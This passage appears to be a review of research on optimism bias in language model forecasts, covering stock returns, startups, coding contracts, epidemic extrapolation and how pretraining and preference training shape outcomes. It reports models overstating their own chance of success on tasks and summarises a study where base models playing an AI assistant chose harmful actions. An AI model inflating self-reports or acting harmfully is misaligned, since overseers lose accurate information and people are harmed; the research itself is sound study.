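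A similar difficulty affects their test of a warning. They told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell by 3.6 points, from 49.5 to 46.0 after rounding, which they describe as removing about a third of its Skew of +10. It is unclear which questions that mean covers, since a Skew of +10 implies that the success and failure estimates together average 55. More importantly, a model could follow the warning exactly without changing its Skew. If it lowered its estimate of success from 70 to 60 and raised its estimate of failure from 45 to 55, its forecast for the plan would be much more pessimistic, but its Skew would still be +15.

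The last two experiments applied the formula to ratings that were not probabilities, using ten scenarios and seven models. In the recommendation track, a model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend a course of action and, separately, the alternative. Six of the seven models had negative scores, from −13 to about −70, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution. Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means that its two ratings added up to only about 30. On average it advised against both the action and the alternative, including alternatives as safe as cooking a familiar recipe for dinner guests. That looks more like a reluctance to recommend anything than a preference for safe options. The two options also did not always cover every possibility. For example, a council that should not approve a bike-lane proposal in its current form might amend it instead of setting it aside for further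 study.

In the salience track, models were asked how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were. All seven models scored between +16 and +42, which Cho and Koshiyama call uniformly optimistic. But the two ratings don't have to add up to 100. A careful adviser might rate both the baker's chance to expand and her risk of bankruptcy at 70 out of 100, and this even-handed answer would score +40. An average rating of about 71 for both would produce +42, the highest score in the experiment. The paper is also inconsistent about the task, because the prompt in its appendix asks for the three most important factors and whether each is positive or negative, while the results are described as ratings out of 100.

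Cho and Koshiyama conclude from these two tracks that a model's bias can reverse depending on the kind of question. A simpler explanation is that models readily rate things as important but seldom recommend anything strongly, and they could do both without predicting how the plan will turn out.

### Changing only what someone wants

A better way to test for optimism is to ask about the same event twice, changing only whether it would be welcome. For example, a researcher could ask a model how likely a supermarket is to open on an empty site next to a bakery. In the first version, the baker would lose customers to the supermarket. In the second, she owns the site and would collect the rent. If nothing in the description gives her any influence over the decision, the probability should be the same in both versions. An optimistic model will give a higher probability in the second.

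Overclaiming cannot produce this difference, because both questions mention the same event. In the earlier notation, the answers are *p* + *y* + *w* when the event is welcome and *p* + *y* − *w* when it is unwelcome. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*w*, so the overclaiming cancels and the optimism remains, which is the reverse of what happens with Skew.

Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, used this kind of design to test for wishful thinking. Their scenarios involved a ball drawn from an urn, a hurricane approaching Florida, an American football match and a match of quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. In each prompt, they gave the model a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, supposedly based on simulations, and asked for its own estimate. In the urn scenario, a blue ball won the player $10,000 in some prompts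 and lost the player $10,000 in others. In the sports scenarios, the question was always about the same team, but the person watching supported that team, its opponent or neither, depending on the prompt.

They ran the main experiment in spring 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, asking each question ten times. What the person wanted usually made little difference. Clear wishful thinking appeared in only two cases, both in sport and both when the prompt told the model to answer as "Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida". With a stated probability of 50%, Sonnet 3.7 gave the football team an average of 66.5% when Taylor was its devoted fan and 40% when Taylor supported the other side. In the quidditch scenario, DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33%. In a few other combinations, estimates were higher for a hoped-for win but no lower for a feared defeat.

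Some results at other probabilities are hard to interpret. When the stated chance was 75%, DeepSeek V3 gave 26% while playing a fan of the opposing team. That is close to the opposing team's 25% chance, so the model may have answered for the wrong team.

Even the two clear cases are weak evidence that the models themselves are optimistic. Sports fans are often overconfident about their teams, so a model that plays a fan well should be overconfident too. When the prompt told the models to imagine being in the situation but gave them no character to play, their answers showed no clear pattern.

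In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella added six models, four of which were designed to reason at length before answering. They used only the urn, with a stated probability of 50%, and tried to induce wishful thinking. Some prompts told the model to let the character's emotions guide it and added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Under these instructions, three models gave higher estimates when the outcome would win money and lower ones when it would lose money. Claude Opus 3 gave 65.7% when a blue ball would win money and 35.5% when it would lose money. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning showed the same pattern, though Sonnet's was much weaker. Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 also went above 50% in a practice round with no money at stake, apparently because of the word "hopeful".

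These mostly negative results should not reassure the baker much. Each prompt supplied a probability that the model could repeat, and Cho and Koshiyama found that bias disappeared under that condition. The baker's question includes no probability. The hurricane scenario was also a poor test of desire, because it treated a strike on Florida as desirable for someone who had already paid to evacuate. That person might feel vindicated if the storm hit but would hardly want it to. A stronger study would use business scenarios without stated probabilities, like those in OptimismBench, and change only who stands to gain.

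*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested optimism by changing whose future the question was about. The study covers thirty biases in twenty models, with a thousand tests for each bias, all set in management. For optimism, a model estimates how likely an abstract person is to face a good or bad situation, and then how likely the model itself is to face it. The model counts as optimistic if it rates a good situation as more likely for itself than for the person, or a bad one as less likely. Both questions describe the same event, so a general tendency to overclaim should largely cancel out here too.

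Scores can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o's average for optimism was 0.14. A model would get that score on a single test if it gave someone else a 60% chance of a promotion and itself a 70% chance. Optimism is 24th of the thirty biases in the results for all twenty models, which appear to be ordered from the strongest average bias to the weakest. The test resembles Weinstein's comparison of students with their classmates, but a language model, unlike a student, has no career, so it is unclear what its own chance of a promotion means or what the right answer would be. A model might also rate its own chances highly and still be realistic about those of the person asking.

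Another test by Malberg and colleagues is closer to a business forecast. In the prompt, an organisation has just hired the model to supervise an activity that typically succeeds half the time, and the model must estimate its own chance of success. Any answer above 50% counts as an illusion of control, and GPT-4o scored 0.15. But in some versions, the model is also highly familiar with the activity or has full freedom in how to run it. A manager with those advantages might reasonably expect to do better than average, so part of the score may reflect sound judgement.

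## Projections checked against what happened

Paired questions can show that a model's answers contradict each other, but finding out which answer is wrong requires checking them against outcomes. Researchers have compared models' forecasts with later stock returns, company valuations, crowdfunding totals, epidemic case counts and coding task results. The forecasts were often too high. In some studies, though, the models were extending a trend rather than being optimistic, and in one they judged ventures better than experienced managers did.

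### When the model may already know the outcome

The easiest way to check projections against outcomes is to ask about past events. A researcher could describe a bakery as it was in 2019, ask a language model for the bakery's chance of surviving three years, and look up whether it did. But if the model's training text runs to 2024, that text may include a local newspaper's report that the bakery closed, and a low estimate may come from the report instead of any judgement about bakeries. Economists call this look-ahead bias. It usually makes a model seem more accurate than it would be about the real future, so a test on past events can miss optimism that would appear in projections of next year.

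Researchers can remove names and dates from the question, although a founder's career or an unusual run of numbers may still let the model recognize the case. They can also ask about events after the model's training cutoff, as long as the model cannot search the web. The safest method is to record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, but researchers then have to wait for the outcome to check them.

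### Stock returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on American shares. They picked 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and ten companies of different sizes for each month, for 500 cases in total. In each case GPT-4o received five to ten years of monthly returns, with nothing to identify the company, and forecast the next month's return.

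The past returns in the data averaged 1.38% a month, and the stocks then returned an average of 1.12%. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.0%. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is about 27% and 1.12% is about 14%. A single month's return is mostly noise, so 500 of them would be weak evidence on their own. However, a February 2025 draft by Chen and colleagues used 10,000 cases and found a similar gap, with an average forecast of 2.2% against 1.4% in the past data and 1.15% afterwards.

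The excess is partly because GPT-4o rarely forecast a loss. That is reasonable for any one stock, since few people hold shares they expect to lose money on. But if a forecaster carries strong gains forward and replaces losses with zero, the forecasts will be too high on average. The missing losses do not explain all of the excess, because GPT-4o's middle and upper forecasts were also higher than the matching past averages.

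GPT-4o's average forecast was too high, yet it underestimated how often a stock has a very good month. Chen and colleagues also asked it for a low and a high figure that should enclose the actual return 80% of the time. The range enclosed it 69% of the time, while a range taken directly from past returns would have enclosed it 78% of the time. About 19% of actual returns were above GPT-4o's high figure, where 10% should have been, and 11% were below the low one. The finding about the range's width is less settled than the one about the average, since the range enclosed 76.9% of returns in the February draft.

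In another test, GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week, using the previous twelve weeks of returns. It did this for 1,283 contests that people had entered on a website called Forcerank. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. It reacted most strongly to recent gains, whereas the contestants reacted more strongly to losses than to gains. Stocks that have just risen tend to slip back over such short periods, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do worse.

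Look-ahead bias is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking test with simulated contests from March to November 2024, after GPT-4o's December 2023 cutoff, and GPT-4o relied on recent returns about as heavily as before. This check covers only the rankings, but look-ahead bias is also unlikely to explain the inflated averages, because a model that had memorized the outcomes should have forecast them more accurately.

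GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly when the researchers relabelled the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows. Their most effective revised prompt, which told it to reflect first on a well-known paper about investors who extrapolate, reduced the tendency by only about 30%. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk in which Green said that models show these biases even though they can describe the research on them.

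Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the American stock market would rise or fall over the next six months. On a scale from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise, its answers averaged 0.37, while members of an association of individual investors averaged about 0.07 in surveys from 1987 to 2024. GPT-4o was more optimistic than the investors, but not necessarily more optimistic than outcomes justified, since the market rose over most six-month periods in those years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from other companies, gave broadly similar answers, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67.

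### Startups and coding contracts

An early test on startups found a much cruder optimism. In *SSFF*, Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of fifty startups and their founders and asked which would succeed. Ten had succeeded, defined as reaching a valuation above $500 million. GPT-4o picked all ten, but only 21.28% of its picks had succeeded, which implies that it picked 47 of the fifty. Its predictions were right for 26% of the startups, compared with 20% if it had predicted success for all fifty and 80% if it had predicted failure for all fifty.

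Fifty startups is a small sample, and GPT-4o's training data may have included information about some of the winners. The definition of success is also strict. Many healthy companies never come near $500 million, so a forecaster who took "success" to mean a business that lasts would predict it far too often by this standard. Wang and colleagues, two of whom work at an investment firm, wanted to show the value of their own system, which adds statistical models and web searches to the language model. Their best version was right half the time, but it still predicted success for 33 startups, of which nine succeeded. They suspect that GPT-4o gave too much weight to the founders' claims, but they did not test this.

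A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show the probability behind it. GPT-4o might have assigned most of these startups a 25% chance and answered yes because that chance seemed worth taking. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) instead asked models for the probability that they would succeed at programming tasks, which have quick and clear outcomes.

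In a first experiment, researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most still tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they solved than for those they failed. Newer and larger models did not generally give more realistic estimates, except in Anthropic's Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident.

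The next experiment attached money to the estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, and the model could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for each accepted task it solved and lost $1 for each one it failed. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve about half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in view, so the model could learn from its failures. The researchers ran the sequence 512 times.

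All the models kept estimating their chance of success at more than 50%, even after failing half of the tasks they attempted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting only about half the time, which made it a profit. It earned more mainly because it accepted fewer contracts, as it had become hardly any better at recognising which tasks it could solve.

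The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their own estimates, with some extra caution. For example, a forecaster who sees a 70% chance of winning a dollar and a 30% chance of losing one should take the bet. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the inflated estimates, not poor reasoning about risk, caused the bad decisions.

In a longer experiment, ten models worked through 499 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered information about each problem. Models designed to reason at length did no better than the others.

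These results are a reason for caution when giving a model a long job based on its own estimate, but they are less directly relevant to the bakery, which is someone else's venture. The researchers also asked only about success, so overclaiming could explain the inflated estimates. The stock forecasts do not have this weakness, because Chen and colleagues asked for a return rather than the probability of an event.

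### Good rankings and inflated chances

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports much better performance. The study used thirty American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the training cutoffs of the models tested. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, the researchers collected predictions about which projects would raise the most. The campaigns were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked into the predictions, which the researchers then deposited in a public archive.

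Each model read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more money. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons in all, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The same comparisons were divided among 346 people with management experience. Three investors with business-school training ranked all thirty projects on camera, working from paper so that they could not use AI.

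The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no better than chance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. Most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

The study is a draft, and with only thirty projects, luck could have had a large effect on the results. The gap between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The managers were also better at picking the projects that raised the most money. Their top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's top five raised 50%. On a second set of 26 projects, the models' scores were somewhat lower, but the GPT-5 models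 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well. Money pledged on Kickstarter is only a rough guide to a venture's future, since a popular campaign can still end in a product that never ships.

The tournament does not contradict the studies that found inflated forecasts, because a model can rank ventures correctly and still overestimate their chances. Suppose three bakeries' true chances of success are 10%, 30% and 50%, and a model estimates 30%, 50% and 70%. Each estimate is 20 points too high, but a tournament that scores only the order would not penalise the model, because the order is correct.

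The Brier score does penalise it. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bakery succeeds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. For a true chance *q* and a forecast *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

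The term *q*(1 − *q*) reflects luck that no forecaster can remove, and (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for misjudging the chance. Here the model is off by 0.2 for every bakery, so the penalty is 0.04 each.

| True chance | Model's estimate | Expected Brier score with the true chance | Expected Brier score with the model's estimate | Investor who needs at least 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.13 | Declines either way |
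| 30% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.25 | Invests only because of the model |
| 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.29 | Invests either way |

An error with a small penalty can still change a decision. Suppose a successful bakery pays back $2.22 for every dollar invested and a failed one pays nothing, so an investor breaks even at a 45% chance of success. She would back one bakery if she knew the true chances, but the model's estimates lead her to back a second. That bakery's true chance of success is 30%, so she can expect to get back about 67 cents per dollar (0.30 × $2.22). If she knew that the model was always 20 points too high, she could subtract them, but she would need a record of its past forecasts to find that out. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money on coding contracts by accepting fewer of them, while its ability to tell them apart stayed about the same.

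The example shows only that a model can be optimistic and still rank well. Csaszar and colleagues did not ask the models how much any project would raise, so the models' expectations may have been realistic or far too high. Models also don't always rank well, as GPT-4o's stock contests show. A written description of a new product may give a language model more useful information than twelve weeks of returns.

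### Growth that breaks off

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of series of numbers that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. They compared up to 29 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their capability by an index that combines many standard tests.

Suppose a bakery's bread becomes famous online and its weekly sales rise from 100 loaves to 200 and then 400 in successive months. A forecaster who fits a straight line to these figures expects weekly sales of about 1,300 loaves six months later. One who notices that sales are doubling each month expects 25,600. The second forecaster has understood the pattern better, but will be far more wrong if the craze ends and sales drop back to 300.

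Merrill and colleagues reproduced this situation with fifty simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models received data only from the rise and gave five points on the range of possible outcomes, including a high figure that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time. The correlation between a model's capability and its accuracy was −0.62. When the numbers instead grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden fall alone did not cause the negative correlation. The more capable models raised their high figures to follow the growth, but their low figures were about the same as those of the weaker models.

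The researchers then gave the models real series as bare numbers, without saying what they measured.

| Series | If growth continues | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | Bad news | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years after December 2005 | Good news for owners | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | Bad news | −0.59 |
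| Measles cases in American states, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | Bad news | −0.41 |

This error is extrapolation, not optimism. Overestimating house prices in 2008 is too hopeful from an owner's point of view, but overestimating measles or inflation is too gloomy, and the same models did both. The models had no information about whether the numbers stood for houses or infections, so a bias towards good news can hardly explain the error. A researcher who had tested only house prices might well have reported that more capable models are more optimistic.

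However, extrapolation does not fully explain GPT-4o's stock forecasts. If GPT-4o had extrapolated gains and losses equally, its errors would have largely cancelled out over 500 cases, and its average forecast would have stayed near the past figure of 1.38%. The average was higher because GPT-4o was less likely to extrapolate losses than gains, which is closer to optimism in the ordinary sense.

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because they knew the growth had ended, so those results can't be used to estimate how often models fail in this way. The measles data are better evidence because they cover 1,339 seasons in individual states, whether or not the outbreak was severe. More capable models were more accurate on the measles data two weeks ahead, and less accurate only at longer range. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger size and post-training each made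 the errors worse when growth stopped.

Telling the models what the numbers measured made no difference for hyperinflation, although they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks when asked directly. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. For COVID-19, naming the country and the starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The models may have applied what they knew about epidemics, but they had probably also read how each country's outbreak went, and this test cannot separate the two explanations.

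Yes-or-no questions can also hide this failure. Merrill and colleagues ran part of their study in a computer strategy game, whose worlds are new, so no model can have read about them. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, scored with the Brier score (a correlation of +0.45), but worse when they forecast the quantities themselves at long range (−0.42). If a bakery ends up selling 300 loaves a week, forecasts of 400 and 25,600 both give the right answer to "Will the bakery sell more than 200 loaves a week?", though the difference matters to a baker deciding how many ovens to buy.

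### Executives who asked ChatGPT

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article for Harvard Business Review, describes an experiment on how consulting ChatGPT changes people's forecasts. Managers and executives saw a chart of the recent share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, which had risen steeply, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. Half then discussed the stock with their peers, the other half asked ChatGPT about it, and everyone forecast again. The article's abstract reports nearly 300 participants, while *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a news report, reports over 300.

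The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including ChatGPT's reliance on past trends, the authority people grant it, and the restraining effect of a group.

The experiment covers one stock, one assistant and a horizon of one month. If Nvidia's price had suddenly jumped, the ChatGPT group might have been the more accurate one. The change in the forecasts is firmer evidence than the loss of accuracy, because it does not depend on what the market did afterwards. But Nvidia had been rising, so an assistant that extends trends would have pushed the executives in the same direction as one that favours good news. Repeating the experiment with a company whose shares had been falling would help to distinguish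 these two explanations.

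## What training contributes: text, then human preferences

A language model could acquire a bias towards good outcomes from the text it learns to predict, or later, when developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers have studied both stages, but mostly with single words, book reviews and multiple-choice questions, so applying their results to a story about a bakery usually requires an inference.

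### The document a model is continuing

A base model predicts how a document continues, not what will happen to the people in it. Suppose it receives the line "Three years after opening, the bakery on Mill Street". The line could come from a business plan, whose author wants a loan and will describe rising sales, or from a press release, which firms seldom use to announce falling sales. A local newspaper is more likely to write about the bakery if it wins a prize, burns down or closes. In a dystopian novel, people may be queuing there for rationed bread. Training adjusts the model to reproduce these patterns in writing, whether or not they match what usually happens to bakeries.

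*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post about OpenAI's early models, compares a base model's prompt to a window onto the possible worlds that fit the words so far. Each sample fills in a past as well as a future. The baker might have a rich uncle in one continuation and have been in debt since the day she opened in another. The post's experiments are informal, but this point follows from what base models learn to do.

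A base model's chance of a good ending is therefore an average over the kinds of document that fit the opening:

P(ending) = sum over document types of P(type) × P(ending in that type)

The table works this out for two types of document, with invented figures.

| | Good ending | Mixed ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| News reports | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| One-third plans, two-thirds news | 40% | 35% | 25% |

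If the heading "Business plan" appeared above the opening line, good endings would rise from 40% to 70%, with no change to the facts about the bakery. A conversation with an assistant is also a kind of document. Post-training teaches the model to continue every request as a helpful reply, whereas the base model could continue it as many kinds of document. If the helpful replies in its training resemble business plans more than news reports, the model's projections will become more hopeful, even if nobody rewarded happy endings.

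### Positive words and unhappy books

The best-known evidence that human writing leans positive comes from ratings of single words. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) took the most common words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, drawn from books, news outlets, social media, websites, subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. Across about five million ratings, the median word was above neutral in all 24 collections, including those from the news.

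An earlier study, *Positivity of the English language* (2011), also found that positive words strongly outnumber negative ones in English. In both studies, common words were hardly happier than rare ones. This counts against the idea that models' output is cheerful simply because models tend to use common words and those words happen to be happy.

A text can describe an unhappy event using several words that most people would rate as pleasant, as in "The bakery lost its customers, its profits and its friends." Dodds and colleagues also point out that a positive vocabulary does not make every text positive. They tracked the average happiness of the words through three nineteenth-century novels and found that *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* end on a low, while *The Count of Monte Cristo* ends on a rise.

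GPT-4's plots ended in a fall far less often than the film plots that Tian and colleagues collected, even though models have plenty of fiction with unhappy endings to learn from. GPT-4 was very probably trained on thousands of film synopses. If that text alone determined how its stories end, its mix of endings should have been closer to the films'. The gap suggests that post-training or the wording of the request also mattered, but the researchers did not run the same test on GPT-4's base model.

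Neither study of words separates statements about the future from statements about the past. To find out how training text portrays the future, someone would have to pick out the plans, predictions and imagined futures in a large sample and count how many describe good outcomes. Without such a count, the idea that models project good outcomes because people write about them is plausible but unproven.

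### What models learn from text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the training text about artificial intelligence to test whether a model trained on text about dangerous AI systems becomes more likely to act like one. Their filter, which looked for general discussion of AI and for hostile machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, flagged 9.3% of the main training data. That figure includes neutral discussion, so it doesn't measure how negatively the text portrays AI.

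The researchers then trained four models from scratch: one on the unfiltered text, one on the filtered text, and two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic writing, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly when the stakes were high. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one in thousands of scenarios, only some of which resembled the synthetic documents.

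| Training text | Harmful choices, similar scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

These were base models, so each choice was in effect a prediction of what a character called "an AI assistant" would do next. A small addition to the training text changed that prediction greatly. The effect of the good examples also persisted after post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model whose training text included them made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unfiltered text. The model whose training text included the bad examples also made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what its base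 version would suggest.

Tice and colleagues measured choices rather than forecasts, so their results apply to projections only by analogy. A closer experiment would add accounts of failed businesses to the training text and then ask the model how a bakery will do. If the analogy holds, a modest number of such accounts could noticeably change the forecast, and they might work even if added late. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of the base model's training.

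Models can learn both that AI is dangerous and that it pays well. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked eleven assistants for ranked advice on investments, courses of study, careers and startups. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the top-five lists, usually in first place. It appeared in nearly every list of startup ideas and in 41% of the investment lists. These figures measure how readily the assistants recommend AI, but there is no standard for how often a good adviser would.

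Two further tests had such a standard. In the first, the assistants estimated salaries for about 2,000 American jobs, half of them in AI and half matched to those by occupation, state, industry and level. They overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%. When the researchers replaced an ordinary job title with an AI one and changed nothing else, the estimate rose by 10.2%. The official figures for the same pairs of jobs differed by only 2.7%. But those figures are standard wages for an occupation and area. Employers may pay more for AI work, so part of the excess could be accurate.

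The other test avoids this problem. The assistants estimated how many degrees and certificates a college programme awarded in a given year, and the prompt included the previous year's number when there was one. They overestimated AI programmes about 28% more than closely matched programmes in computer science, networking and similar fields. All eleven models favoured AI in both tests.

Trabelsi and colleagues asked about jobs and courses that already existed, so the answers are estimates of the recent past, not forecasts. Still, they suggest that optimism can depend on the subject. If the same holds for business plans, a bakery with "AI-powered ordering" would get a better forecast than the same bakery with an ordinary website. The researchers tested only finished assistants, so the results don't show whether the enthusiasm comes from the training text, post-training or both.

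### How preference training shifts the odds

In preference training, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. Under the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores differ by 1, people choose the better answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 0.5, about 62%.

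When developers adjust the assistant to score well, they also penalise it for moving far from the model it started as, because a model that pursues the score alone tends to drift into strange text. The training tries to maximise

average reward − β × D(new, old)

Here D measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

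new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result, but its β is the inverse of the β used here. To see why this solution is the best one, call its probabilities the target. The quantity to be maximised can then be written as β log Z − β × D(new, target). The first term is fixed, and D is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, so the maximum is at the target. Real training only approximates the target.

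Suppose 40% of the starting model's bakery stories end well, and people mildly prefer good endings. The calculation below uses rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and a β of 0.5.

| Ending | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/0.5) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 71% |
| Mixed | 35% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Bad | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 6% |

Bad endings fall from 25% of the stories to about 6%, even though more than a quarter of people comparing a good ending with a bad one would choose the bad one. The stories also become less varied, as the chance that two of them have the same kind of ending rises from about 35% to 56%. A weaker penalty strengthens both effects. With a β of 0.25, about 89% of the stories end well and 1% end badly.

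The two effects do not always occur together. If 10% of the starting model's endings were good, 20% mixed and 70% bad, the same rewards would change those shares to about 37%, 27% and 35%. The stories would become both more hopeful and more varied, because the preference would reduce the share of bad endings, which were the most common.

A preference for good endings also does not change the relative frequency of plots that end well. If the model wrote about a successful café twice as often as a successful wholesaler before preference training, it will still do so afterward, because both endings earn the same reward. The plots would become uniform too only if people preferred some plots to others, as they may if they like familiar text.

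The new probabilities in the example, 71%, 23% and 6%, are almost the same as the 70%, 25% and 5% for business plans. A researcher who saw only the assistant's stories could not tell whether people had rewarded happy endings or post-training had taught the model to write as if for a bank. This problem is general because, as Christian and colleagues explain, under mild conditions the difference between any two models can be written as the effect of some reward. So an assistant being more hopeful than its base model does not prove that the people who compared answers wanted hopeful ones.

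### A reward for positivity

When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too weak, nearly all the probability ends up on whatever scores highest. *Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts a case described by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. While he was there, the company accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever opening the model received, its story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model simply ended the story and began another about a wedding.

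The account is second-hand, and Christiano's colleagues tried only openings from a collection of fiction. The reward also came from a measure of positive sentiment, not from people's choices between answers. The case shows that a reward for positivity can produce cheerful, nearly identical stories. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether ordinary preference training rewards positivity.

The same post describes responses that were uniform but not cheerful. Its author asked another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, for a story about an attorney hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. Across the responses, the attorney kept leaving almost as soon as the story began, and the Google employees were usually disappointed or relieved. The author originally attributed this kind of repetition to training on human preferences, but added a correction after learning that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002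 in some other way. At least one other training method can therefore make a model's responses repetitive.

### What reward models score highly

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the answer is so short, they could have ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

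Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should for that question. In eight of the ten models, the score also distinguished more finely among positive words, rising more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. If the same pattern holds for stories, preference training would give an assistant clear guidance about which of two happy endings is better and much less about which of two bad endings is more convincing.

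The researchers then asked for "the worst thing ever". Negative words now scored higher, and on average the models distinguished more finely among them, though only five of the ten did so individually. So reward models adjust their scores to the question rather than simply favouring cheerful words. A user who asks "How will my bakery be doing in three years?" is asking for neither the best nor the worst.

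When Christian and colleagues searched for longer answers with very high scores, the highest-scoring answers to the "worst thing" question scored lower than those to the "best thing" question, and often included a statement that the matter was subjective. They suggest that this may reflect a more general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate. They also suspect that the finer discrimination among positive words comes partly from developers asking people which answer is better, not which is worse.

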